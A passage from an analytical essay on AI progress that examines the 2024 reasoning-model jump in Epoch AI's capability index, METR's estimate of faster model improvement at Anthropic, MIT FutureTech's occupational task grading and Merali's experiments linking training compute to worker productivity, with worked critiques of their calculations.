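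A jump of one or two years is far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a substantial discontinuity. To reach that threshold, a model would have had to gain more than 60 ECI points at once, three times the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

Faster growth soon added more than the initial jump. Since September 2024 the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year, 8 more per year than non-reasoning models. When o1-mini appeared, it was about 5 points above the old trend, and the faster growth would add another 5 points to that lead in about eight months. This fits Grace's tentative observation that jumps in technology tend to coincide with lasting changes in speed, even though the jump here was small.

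### What changed in 2024

Three changes happened within a few months of each other. Developers used much more reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to rewarded answers. Models began to write out their reasoning. They also used far more inference compute, partly because a long chain of reasoning takes more calculations than a short answer. Epoch AI can't separate the three changes, and its label "reasoning models" covers all three.

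Ho and colleagues' formula for capability and training compute helps to show what could have happened:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here F is training compute, k is the gain from more compute, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k within each of three generations of Meta's Llama by comparing models of different sizes that were trained in the same way. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units. At the frontier's average pace of 0.55 units a year, that is a little over eight months of progress.

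With the old training method, matching o1-mini's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have taken about eight times the compute. o1-mini was the smaller version of o1, so a giant training run probably doesn't explain the lead. A better method, which raises b, can produce a jump at the same F. The faster trend afterwards could have come from faster growth in F, continued improvement in b or a higher k. All of Epoch AI's curves use dates, so they can't show how much each contributed. The estimate of k is also uncertain, since it ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three generations.

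Compute may still have driven much of the faster trend, because the compute used for reinforcement learning can grow tenfold with little change in total training compute. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute to train a model to predict text and 1 unit for reinforcement learning. Raising reinforcement learning to 10 units increases the total by only 9%, and raising it to 100 slightly less than doubles the original total. Another tenfold increase would take the total from 200 to 1,100. A developer can therefore expand reinforcement learning very quickly at first, but later only as fast as its total compute grows. According to Epoch AI, companies including OpenAI and Anthropic indicated in early 2025 that they could keep expanding reinforcement learning at their current rate for one or two years at most.

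The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest. If more compute had raised every ability by the same amount, progress on WeirdML should have sped up too. The break is therefore poor support for the claim that compute alone drives general intelligence, because how developers used the compute seems to have mattered a great deal.

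The timing also doesn't fit perfectly, because the ECI trend broke in April 2024, five months before o1-preview. The date of the break is uncertain because there are so few frontier models, but some of the acceleration may have had an earlier cause.

### Anthropic's faster progress since October 2025

A small team spent eleven weeks on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

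METR concluded that Anthropic had probably been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes unreleased models. Scores on this index grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

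Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its old pace and ended the year about eleven months ahead of its earlier trend. That lead was also too small for the acceleration to count as a substantial discontinuity.

Much of METR's case is not public because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR could still share its main conclusions and describe the important gaps. It also acknowledged that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Globaia reports that METR thinks the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

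Anthropic had come close to the same conclusion. In its August risk report, it said that AI was speeding up the company's progress, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, and that METR used that version to calculate a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator.

The shape of the acceleration is harder to establish than its average size. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a one-off jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no change in slope, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also matched the data well. The difference matters for forecasts because a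 jump from a larger family of models may not recur soon, while a steeper slope keeps adding to the lead over the old trend.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other causes had probably played a larger part in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

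*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist has run since 2024, offers a rival account. On this account, the industry's acceleration in 2024 was really OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models did not speed up until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by a factor of about two. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's speed-up, because agents were too weak in 2024. Anthropic's could be the same gain from reinforcement learning, a year later.

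That account could help explain why METR's figure falls to 1.4 when it includes models from every developer. OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 falls within METR's earlier period, so it would already have raised the pace that METR compares later progress with. METR offered two other possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks. Future data could help to decide, because Anthropic's pace should settle at the new slope if late adoption is the cause, but keep rising if the cause is growing help from AI.

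Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes a different objection. Researchers need compute to test ideas as well as to train finished models, and a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute. He models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Doubling labour alone makes progress 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both makes it twice as fast. After accounting for growth in research compute, he estimates that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%.

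*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses METR's conclusion to estimate how much AI must be helping. Training compute also contributes to capability, so if better algorithms supplied the whole acceleration, they had to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiments matter equally, research labour must have grown by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times because easy ideas run out sooner when progress is fast. Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold increase, but people's impressions of their own productivity are weak evidence. The calculation also gives a much lower figure if Tadepalli is right about research compute.

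### Fast growth without a break

An intelligence explosion need not contain a discontinuity, as AI Impacts pointed out, and some simple algebra shows why. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a formula for the progress of algorithms:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms and E is the compute used for experiments. The constant β reflects how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ reflects how much additional experiments help. The percentage growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β, so if E stays fixed, this rate falls as the algorithms improve.

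Now let E be total research effort, and suppose that better AI increases it in proportion to A^φ. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λφ−β). If λφ is smaller than β, AI adds too little research effort to offset the growing difficulty, and progress slows. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If λφ is larger, each doubling of A takes less time than the last.

Suppose the first doubling takes twelve months and λφ exceeds β by about 0.32, so that each later doubling takes 80% as long as the one before.

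| Months passed | Doublings so far | Growth in A | Growth if every doubling took 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 22 | 2 | 4-fold | 3.5-fold |
| 40 | 5 | 32-fold | 10-fold |
| 54 | 10 | About 1,000-fold | 22-fold |
| 59 | 20 | About 1,000,000-fold | 31-fold |

Someone who always expected the next doubling to take as long as the last would never be off by more than two and a half months. Yet the formula reaches infinity after five years, with most of the growth in the final few months. Real progress would hit some limit first, such as the supply of chips.

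A total can also grow at an accelerating rate when each of its parts grows at a steady rate. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic's share grew, their combined growth rate rose towards tenfold without either company needing to speed up. An accelerating curve is therefore weak evidence of a feedback loop without a measure of how much AI contributes to research.

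Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three steps: better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He regards METR's findings as strong evidence for the first step. The second is less certain. Progress has doubled without a matching acceleration in compute, which supports this step, but a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow progress later. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, which would tie their discovery to bigger training runs. On the third step, he sees a little evidence that research effort produces more improvement than he had thought, because reinforcement learning made progress easier. He concludes that the loop could still speed up or fade once AI does all the research, but that progress would become two to three times as fast even if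 the loop faded.

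## Text-based work tasks graded by experienced workers

Most evidence that AI has improved faster since 2024 comes from programming and mathematics. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) studied a much wider range of work at MIT FutureTech, a group that researches the economics of AI. They asked people to grade AI models' answers to tasks from their own occupations. They wanted to know whether AI progress is a "crashing wave", which suddenly makes a narrow set of tasks automatable, or a "rising tide", which gradually improves performance on most tasks at once. They found a rising tide in preliminary results published in April, based on 17,205 grades, and again in July, with 60,845 grades on 6,648 tasks.

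### How the researchers built and graded the tasks

The tasks come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation. OpenAI's GPT-4 estimated that a language model could speed up 11,768 of the database's 18,786 tasks by more than 10%. GPT-5 then wrote scenarios of up to about 150 words for each of these tasks and checked that a model could complete them in text alone with the information provided.

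In one five-minute scenario, a restaurant's till has failed and a waiter must write three separate bills for a table of five, with half-price starters and different taxes on food and alcohol. In a week-long scenario, a training specialist must design a nine-month programme for future supervisors at a manufacturer with 1,200 employees.

The researchers collected answers of up to 700 words from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. They recruited graders through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and required at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each grader confirmed that a scenario was realistic, graded five models' answers to it without being told that AI had written them, and estimated how long the task would take a person. The median estimate was 2 hours 45 minutes.

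Grades ran from 1 to 9. Answers graded 1 to 3 were not useful, and those graded 4 to 6 were useful after editing. A 7 meant the answer was "minimally sufficient" without edits, an 8 meant it was of average quality, and a 9 meant it was superior. The main analysis counts a grade of 7 or more as a success, and 60% of all answers reached that standard.

### Why the steepness of the curve matters

The researchers' argument depends on how steep the success–duration curve is. If it is steep, models nearly always succeed at short tasks and nearly always fail at long ones. As models improve, they start to succeed at longer tasks, and workers who do tasks of those lengths see AI go from useless to dependable in a short time. If the curve is flat, models do almost as well on long tasks as on short ones, and the same improvement raises success a little on tasks of all lengths.

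In the April version, Mertens and colleagues found that making a task ten times as long lowered the log-odds of success by only 0.31. A model with a 60% chance of succeeding at a one-hour task would have about a 52% chance at a ten-hour task. In the larger July sample, the drop was 0.27.

METR's curves for software tasks are much steeper. A typical agent's log-odds of success fall by about 0.6 each time a task doubles in length, or about 2.0 for a task ten times as long. Mertens and colleagues analysed METR's 2025 data and got 1.08 rather than 2.0. One likely reason is that they fitted a single curve to models of very different ability. Those models start to fail at different task lengths, which makes the combined curve flatter.

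| Curve | Drop in log-odds for a task ten times as long | Success on the longer task, if 60% on the shorter one | Growth in the 50% horizon from a gain of 0.31 in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT FutureTech, April | 0.31 | 52% | 10-fold |
| MIT FutureTech, July | 0.27 | 53% | 14-fold |
| METR's data, as analysed by MIT FutureTech | 1.08 | 34% | 1.9-fold |
| A typical agent on METR's tasks | 2.0 | 17% | 1.4-fold |

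A gain of 0.31 in log-odds always raises a 50% success rate on a given task to about 58%. On the April curve, that gain makes the 50% horizon ten times as long. On METR's typical curve, the same increase in horizon would require success on the task to rise from 50% to 88%.

### A horizon that doubles in months and failures that take years to halve

This is how two very different speeds in the April version can both be right. The horizon doubled every 3.8 months, but failure rates took 2.4 to 3.2 years to halve. In the July version, the figures were 2.7 months and 2.2 to 2.8 years.

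In the July coefficients, the leading models' log-odds of success rose by 0.41 a year and fell by 0.31 with each tenfold increase in task length. The horizon therefore grew by a factor of 10^(0.41/0.31), or about 21, every year. If a leading model failed at 40% of tasks of a given length, a leading model a year later would fail at 31% of them.

Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by success rates, because when the curve is almost flat, a tiny improvement can produce a very short doubling time. Their revision supports this choice, since the larger sample shortened the doubling time by more than a quarter but the halving times of failure rates by only 9–15%. Counting only superior answers makes progress look faster by the horizon, which doubles every 1.6 months, but slower by failure rates, which take 3.2 to 4.5 years to halve.

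A 50% horizon is also a poor guide to reliable work when the curve is this flat. With a slope of 0.31, the 80% horizon is about 1/30,000 of the 50% horizon, whereas on METR's tasks it is about a fifth. By the third quarter of 2025, the leading models succeeded at more than 70% of tasks that take people an hour and a half, but the longest tasks they could do with 80% success take people no more than about five minutes.

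Success rates also rise more slowly in the MIT FutureTech study than in METR's results. If METR's horizon doubles every 131 days, success on software tasks of a fixed length gains about 1.7 in log-odds a year, four times the MIT FutureTech rate of 0.41. The firm that reviews its agent's work until the success rate rises from 35% to 92.5% would need reviewers for a little under two years at METR's rate and about seven and a half years at the MIT FutureTech rate.

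### Larger models and newer models

The 41 models vary in size and release date, so the researchers could compare the effects of the two. They counted a model as large if it had more than 100 billion parameters and as new if it came out in 2025. The table uses their fitted formula, which estimates both effects together.

| Type of model | Success on a 10-minute task | Success on a 10-hour task |
|---|---|---|
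| Small, released in 2023–24 | 60% | 49% |
| Large, released in 2023–24 | 69% | 54% |
| Small, released in 2025 | 66% | 57% |
| Large, released in 2025 | 74% | 62% |

Among the older models, large ones did about nine points better than small ones on ten-minute tasks but only about five points better on ten-hour tasks. Newer models did better than older ones at every task length, and among small models the difference was six to eight points. The newer models' slightly larger advantage on long tasks could easily be due to chance.

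Large models usually take more training compute than small ones released at the same time. The pattern therefore suggests that building a bigger model helps less as tasks get longer, and that long tasks depend more on other improvements between generations. Mertens and colleagues suggest that models may need extra training, such as reinforcement learning, to combine short steps into long tasks. Only the newer group includes reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1.

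But the comparison can't show how much compute contributed. Newer models may have used more training compute than older ones of the same size, and reasoning models use more inference compute, so compute may explain some of the newer models' advantage.

Size is also a rough substitute for compute. Several leading developers don't disclose how large their models are, so the researchers used estimates. They also counted all of a model's parameters, although some models use only a fraction of them for each token. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B counts as large but uses about 5 billion parameters per token. Meta's Llama 2 70B, a small model by this measure, uses all 70 billion and so does roughly fourteen times as much calculation per token.

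### Forecasts for 2029 and 2030

In April, Mertens and colleagues projected that models would succeed at most of the tasks 80–95% of the time by 2029. In the July version, they project 88–97% by 2030, with 85–96% for answers of at least average quality and 78–91% for superior answers.

Progress slows over the last few percentage points. At 0.41 a year, a task that the leading models completed 60% of the time in spring 2024 would reach 94% at the start of 2030, but 99% only in 2034. By the researchers' own extrapolation, models would reach near-perfect success at average quality around 2035.

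They describe these forecasts as an upper bound, because growth in compute may become too expensive to sustain and algorithms may improve more slowly. But the forecasts extend a trend from only six quarters, and the newest models in it came out in August 2025. In October 2025, Anthropic's models probably began to improve about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. If that acceleration carries over to ordinary office work, the forecasts could be too low.

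### Whether the curve is really so flat

The task format may explain much of the difference from METR's results. METR's agents have to get many steps right, but in the MIT FutureTech study, a model designs the week-long training programme in a single answer of at most 700 words. It doesn't have to interview managers, negotiate with the union or revise the plan when a site objects, so it has far fewer chances to make mistakes that build on one another.

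Mertens and colleagues point out that the word limit should have hurt long tasks most, which would have made the curve steeper, and that 84% of answers were under 600 words. These points answer the objection that the limit made responses too short, but graders still couldn't penalize mistakes in work that the scenario never required. *Rising Tides*, a layperson's blog post drafted with AI assistance, suggests that graders may also have been more lenient on long tasks.

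The type of occupation seems to matter less than the format. In computer and mathematical jobs, the closest to METR's tasks, the log-odds fell by only 0.29 when tasks were ten times as long. Mertens and colleagues also checked whether METR's very short tasks made its curve steep, but leaving those tasks out lowered their estimate of its steepness only from 1.08 to 0.99.

METR does not seem to have replied to the study, but it had already warned that time horizons don't suit every set of tasks. Its example was SWE-Lancer, in which OpenAI gave models freelance software jobs. A job's price should roughly reflect how long it takes an engineer, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and success, and METR's researcher could not explain why. Some software work may therefore also have a flat curve, which neither the format nor the occupation fully explains.

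Wrong time estimates could also flatten the curve. If some workers report a two-hour task as taking a day, the measured success rate on "day-long" tasks will be closer to the rate on two-hour tasks. Mertens and colleagues simulated such errors and found that the median estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to turn a slope of 1.08 into 0.27, which they consider implausible.

That simulation probably overstates the error needed, because it adds errors to reported times that already contain some. If errors instead account for part of the spread in the reported times, a median error of about 2.4-fold would be enough. METR found that 80% of its experts' estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, which implies a median error of about twofold. Errors of that size would put the true slope at roughly 0.5, which is steeper than reported but still less than half of 1.08.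 They would barely change how fast success rates rose between model generations.

Grading errors could affect both results. Suppose graders reject a fifth of good answers and accept a fifth of bad ones. If models succeeded at 90% of short tasks and 10% of long ones, the measured rates would be 74% and 26%. Progress over time would also look slower, and no model could score above 80%. The researchers doubt that such noise matters much, and they discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected because of quality problems. People who passed every attention check produced almost the same slope as those who failed one, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the slope, though careful graders can still misjudge an answer.

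The slope also varies between types of work. Longer tasks were clearly harder for the models in 11 of the 22 job families, but the researchers found no clear relationship in the other 11, which include law and health care. Estimates for individual families can change a lot with more data. In personal care and service, the estimated drop for a task ten times as long was 0.93 in April and 0.39 in July, when the researchers had almost four times as many grades.

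### Sudden changes that an average can hide

Even a perfectly measured flat success–duration curve would not rule out sudden changes in particular jobs. Suppose there are 100 kinds of task, some short and some long, and models fail completely at each kind until they master it. If they master eight kinds a year, regardless of length, average success rises by eight points a year and the curve is flat. The survey would show a rising tide, but people who do those eight kinds of task would see AI go from useless to reliable all at once.

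The researchers checked whether progress was uneven across job families. On tasks that both older and newer models had attempted, most families improved by similar amounts, which is good evidence that AI didn't suddenly improve in just one broad field. But a family such as management includes many different tasks. To find sudden changes within it, researchers would need to give each new generation of models the same tasks several times and see whether the success rate on each task rises gradually or jumps.

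The best models' answers were usable as they stood about two-thirds of the time. In *We lead MIT's FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, Thompson (2026), who directs the program and is one of the study's authors, acknowledges that AI might handle some tasks well every time and others badly, or might succeed at any given task only some of the time.

The difference matters a great deal to an employer. Take the firm for which a good result is worth $100, an unnoticed failure costs $400, running the AI costs $5 and a review costs $30. If the AI succeeds two-thirds of the time at every kind of job, the firm has to review everything and gains about $32 a job. If the AI always succeeds at two-thirds of the kinds and always fails at the rest, a firm that knows which are which can hand over the good ones without review. It gains $95 on each of those, or about $63 averaged over all its jobs.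 That is twice as much for the same success rate, before subtracting the cost of finding out which jobs are safe to hand over.

### From acceptable answers to paid work

The success rates apply only to tasks chosen because a language model could probably help with them. GPT-4 excluded 7,018 tasks, more than a third of the database, and GPT-5 removed scenarios that needed anything beyond text. The screening may also have flattened the curve by removing tasks that models would fail regardless of task length.

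"Minimally sufficient" is also a low standard. The curves in the April version imply that 63% of answers to one-hour tasks were at least minimally sufficient, 52% were at least average and 28% were superior. Raising the standard from minimally sufficient to average cut the 50% horizon of the leading models of spring 2024 from about three hours to nine minutes. Because the curve is so flat, the horizon will be far shorter for an employer with even slightly stricter standards.

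Each scenario also supplied all the information the model needed. In a real office, someone has to find the relevant files, check that they are up to date and get permission to use them. Mertens told Murray, in *How will AI automation hit*, that the success rates don't show what share of tasks firms can or should automate today. Most jobs also combine text-based tasks with physical work or dealing with people, so a firm could automate several of a worker's tasks and still need the worker.

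Costs can reduce the share much further. In an earlier study of about 1,000 visual tasks, such as checking a bakery's ingredients for spoilage, Thompson and colleagues found that at the prices of the time, firms could profitably automate work accounting for only 23% of the wages paid for those tasks. A computer vision system costs about the same to build whether it does the work of one person or a hundred, so it might pay for itself in a bread factory but not in a corner bakery. Language models are much cheaper to start using because one general model can serve many firms. More of their cost comes from reviewing and correcting their work, and Thompson thinks the step from "usually right" to "reliably right" is often the most expensive.

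## Experiments that link training compute to workers' productivity

Ali Merali, an economist at Yale University, ran two experiments to measure how much language models improve people's work. He randomly assigned workers different models, or none, and compared how quickly and how well they worked. Grading a model's unedited answers can't measure this improvement, because people rewrite some answers, ignore others and ask poor questions.

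### Translators with thirteen models

Merali published *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* in December 2024 and described it as the first experimental evidence on how training compute affects economic outcomes. In the experiment, 300 professional translators worked from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each translated one text without help, then five more either alone or with one of 13 models. They earned a bonus for every translation that three experienced translators graded at least 6 out of 7 on average.

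Each tenfold increase in a model's training compute reduced the time translators took per text by 12.3% and raised their grade by 0.25 points. The time reduction was 21.1% for translators who had been slow when working without AI, and only 4.9% for faster ones. But the texts took only about ten minutes each without AI, and the largest training compute was little more than a hundred times the smallest. The results also might not carry over to other work, because translation is among the occupations where AI can help most.

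### Consultants, analysts and managers

A year later, under the same main title, Merali reported a broader experiment with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Most came from Prolific. The screening required a salary above $40,000 and at least a year's experience, and about 90% of applicants failed it. Participants worked alone or with one of 13 models, ranging from Meta's Llama 2 to OpenAI's GPT-5, according to Merali's online summary, *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*.

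The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. In one, a data analyst had to compare four versions of a grocery website's checkout page and recommend one. In another, a manager had to choose between three steel suppliers for a $50 million construction bid. Other tasks involved working with tools or long documents, such as drawing up a project chart in a spreadsheet or correcting a junior analyst's report against two International Monetary Fund publications.

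Graders with more than five years' experience marked the work out of 7. A participant earned $15 for a grade of at least 2, and $30 for a grade of 5 or more.

People with AI produced work that scored 0.6 points higher than the work of people without it. Merali also reports that AI raised base earnings per minute by 81%, but this looks too high. Merali divides a gain of $0.56 by $0.69, which seems to be the regression's estimate of earnings per minute without AI on one reference task. Averaged over all tasks, people without AI earned $0.98 a minute and people with AI earned $1.47, which is 50% more.

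Average time per task fell much less, from 26.7 minutes to 25.0, and the difference could easily be due to chance. A few very fast workers can raise average earnings per minute even if average time barely changes. Suppose two people each take 30 minutes on a $15 task, so they earn $0.50 a minute. If one then takes 5 minutes and the other 55, their average earnings per minute rise to $1.64, but the two tasks still take an hour in total.

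### How three outcomes change with compute

Merali also had 11 of the models do the analytical tasks, which needed no outside tools, without human help. Graders marked the models' answers by the same standard as the participants' work. The table shows how much each outcome changed with a tenfold increase in training compute. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from zero if compute had no effect. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

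| Outcome | Change per tenfold compute | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade of the model's own work, analytical tasks | +0.51 points | +0.21 to +0.82 | Below 0.01 |
| Time taken by people with AI, all tasks | −6% | −16% to +6% | 0.31 |
| Grade of work by people with AI, analytical tasks | −0.03 points | −0.33 to +0.27 | 0.85 |

The models' own work clearly improved with training compute. The best models averaged more than 6 out of 7, while people without AI averaged 3.5. But people with AI averaged about 4.3 whether their model was weak or strong. They may have worked faster with models trained with more compute, but the experiment was too small to establish that.

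This is the most direct evidence so far that capability and realised usefulness can scale differently. Benchmarks and workplace studies usually use different tasks and standards, and either difference could explain a gap between their results. Here, people and models did the same tasks, graders applied the same standard, and people were randomly assigned a model. The two slopes for grades differ by 0.54 points, about two and a half times the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger than the standard error indicates, because the grades for autonomous work come from only 11 models.

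The interval around the flat result for assisted work extends to a gain of 0.27 points, so it doesn't rule out the 0.25-point gain that Merali found among translators. The evidence supports the claim that compute improved the models' own work more than it improved people's work, but not the stronger claim that better models never improve assisted work.

An employer could also use the model's answers without having a worker edit them. On Merali's fitted line, a model trained with about 5 × 10^24 calculations would score 4.35 on its own, the same as a person using AI. Above that level of compute, the unedited answers would make better analytical memos and save the worker's time. The firm's need for human work would then drop suddenly, as it does when a firm stops reviewing an agent's results.

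### Why better models might not lead to better work

Merali suggests that people can improve a draft that is about as good as their own work, but pull a much better draft back towards their own level. The weakest models scored about 3.3 to 3.7 alone and the strongest scored 5 to 6, but both scored about 4.3 after people edited their drafts. These averages fit his explanation, but he writes in his summary that the mechanism is unknown and that the experiment could provide little evidence about it.

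The bonus may have discouraged people from aiming above a grade of 5, because a 7 paid no more. That could hide improvements at the top of the scale, but it can't explain why the average stayed below 5. Many people with the strongest models missed a bonus they would probably have earned by submitting the model's answer unchanged, which would also have been quicker. They may not have recognised how good the answer was, or may have felt they ought to change it.

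They may also never have seen such a good answer. In the autonomous test, the model received the whole task at once. A participant might have pasted in only part of it, or asked a few narrow questions and written the rest alone. Participants had only one practice task with their assigned model, and they rated their use of it 3.6 out of 5 on average. If poor prompting caused the loss, more practice or a better interface could recover much of it. If people spoiled good drafts, they would need to learn when to leave an answer alone. Merali's website monitored how participants used the models, so comparing those records with the finished work might show which of these happened.

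*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows that a more capable AI need not improve a worker's output, because the worker may respond by delegating more and checking less. This could limit quality on tasks where the model still makes mistakes. But people who gave whole tasks to one of Merali's strongest models and submitted the output unchecked would have averaged 5 or 6, so careless delegation doesn't explain an average of 4.3.

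### Tasks that need tools

AI helped much less with tasks that needed tools than with analytical tasks. It raised earnings, including bonuses, by $1.58 a minute on analytical tasks and by $0.34 a minute on tasks that needed tools. The smaller gain could have been due to chance. The difference between the two gains has a p-value of 0.043, so the evidence that they differ is only moderately strong.

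Participants in this experiment could only exchange text with the models in a chat window. They could ask a model how to build a project chart, but then had to build it themselves. An AI agent with access to a spreadsheet could do that step itself, so the gap is weak evidence of how well agents would handle such work.

Little evidence suggests that analytical tasks and tool tasks scale differently, either. Merali found that each year of model progress reduced the time for analytical tasks by 10.7% and for tool tasks by 4.8%, but both figures were about 10% after he adjusted for participants' backgrounds and abilities. With the same adjustment, the estimated time reduction from a tenfold increase in compute was 1% for analytical tasks and 7% for tool tasks, but neither estimate was clearly different from zero.

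### How much of the gain came from compute

Merali attributes 56% of the yearly reduction in task time to more training compute and 44% to better algorithms. The calculation starts from his estimate that time falls by about 8.3% for each year of progress in the leading models. Training compute grew about sixfold a year, which is 0.79 of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying 0.79 by the 6.1% reduction per tenfold increase gives 4.8% a year from compute. The remaining 3.5% is the contribution of algorithms, along with anything else that changed. (These numbers actually give a split of 58% to 42%, which appears in the study's discussion.)

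The compute estimate is too imprecise to support such a split. Even if the yearly figure were exactly right, the 95% interval for compute's share of the improvement would include both zero and values above 100%.

Newer models tend to have used more compute, and Merali's compute estimate doesn't adjust for release date, so it includes some of the benefit of better algorithms and data. MIT FutureTech's graders, for example, gave newer models higher marks than older ones in the same size category. The estimate could therefore overstate compute's share.

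The yearly figure has a different problem, because it combines the benefit of having a newer model with the benefit of having any model at all. Merali measured each model's release date in months after November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and he assigned month zero to people who had no AI, who account for about a third of the results.

Suppose a third of people have no AI, a third have a model from month 12 and a third have a model from month 24. Both models reduce task time by 10%, so the newer one is no better. A straight line fitted to the three groups' task times would still fall by 5 percentage points a year, which would look like progress between models.

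This effect appears to be large. When Merali included people without AI, grades on analytical tasks rose by 0.38 points a year. Having any AI raised those grades by 0.82 points. In the invented example, the same 0.82-point gain from both models would appear as a rise of 0.41 points a year. The measured rise could therefore come almost entirely from the difference between having AI and not having it. Newer models may still have helped people more, but we can't tell from the slope.

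The compute estimate leaves out people without AI, so the two estimates also describe different groups, and subtracting one from the other doesn't isolate the effect of better algorithms. If half of the 8.3% came from having AI at all, about 4% a year would remain for model progress, less than the 4.8% that Merali attributes to compute alone.

Merali probably meant compute to be the main test. In May 2025 he registered a plan to test whether productivity, measured by time, earnings and grades, rises with compute. The plan resembles this experiment but has 16 models and five professions. Among people who used AI, none of these three measures clearly improved with compute. The better-known figure of 8% a year comes from the comparison by release date.

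### From faster tasks to US productivity

Merali projects that AI will raise US productivity by about 20% over ten years. He adapts a formula from the economist Daron Acemoglu, which multiplies three numbers:

- the share of tasks in the economy that AI can help with, 19.9%
- labour's share of the cost of those tasks, 57%
- the average saving in labour costs on those tasks

To get the last number, Merali starts with the 81% rise in earnings per minute and assumes that task times will keep falling by 8% a year. He uses the fifth year to represent the decade, when tasks would take 66% as long as they do with current AI. Dividing 1.81 by 0.66 gives about 2.75 times the output per minute of a person without AI, a gain of 175%. Multiplying 0.199 by 0.57 and 1.75 gives 19.9%.

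However, a 175% gain in output cuts labour costs by 64%, not 175%, because a task that used to take an hour would now take about 22 minutes. Even if AI did all the exposed work for free, a saving of 100%, the formula would give only 11.3%. US productivity could rise further if the economy shifted strongly towards the tasks that AI made cheaper, but Merali's calculation assumes that the mix of tasks stays the same.

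The table shows how the correct saving changes the projection. Each of the last three rows also changes one assumption.

| Calculation | Saving in labour costs on exposed tasks | Rise in US productivity |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 175% (the output gain) | 19.9% |
| With the output gain converted to a saving | 64% | 7.2% |
| No further progress in models | 45% | 5.1% |
| Initial gain measured by average task time | 38% | 4.3% |
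| AI is worth using on only 23% of exposed tasks | 64% on those tasks | 1.7% |

The most important assumption is that AI will be worth using on every task it can help with. Acemoglu assumed that it would be worth using on only 23% of those tasks within ten years, a figure from the study of visual tasks by Thompson and colleagues. His inputs, which include an average saving of 27%, give a rise of about 0.7%.

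Merali has good reason to reject the 23%, because language models cost much less to start using than computer vision systems. In the translation experiment, AI help with nearly 1,400 tasks cost less than a dollar in total. His productivity figures already include the time workers spent using the models, but not the cost of changing how a firm works or of extra checking by colleagues.

Those costs can absorb much of the gain. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but the firms' software output didn't rise by as much. After firms adopted AI agents, reviewing code took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision, so review became a bottleneck. Merali's experiment couldn't detect such a bottleneck, because each participant completed a self-contained task and no colleague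 had to use the result.

Merali suggests that the projected 20% may be a lower bound because it leaves out any effect of AI on the speed of research. Faster research would be a separate source of growth, though, and his experiments provide no evidence about its size.

### Later experiments that vary the model

Other researchers have since compared people who used stronger and weaker models. In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2026), 112 people answered questions about a 406-page flight manual. Each could search the manual directly or ask an assistant that retrieved relevant passages. The assistant ran on a Llama model with 3 billion, 8 billion or 70 billion parameters, chosen at random. With all three models, people using the assistant answered more accurately than the assistant did alone when given each question once. People rated the three versions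 about equally usable and satisfying, so they may not notice much benefit from a larger model. But fewer than 40 people used each model, so the experiment could easily have missed modest differences in these ratings.

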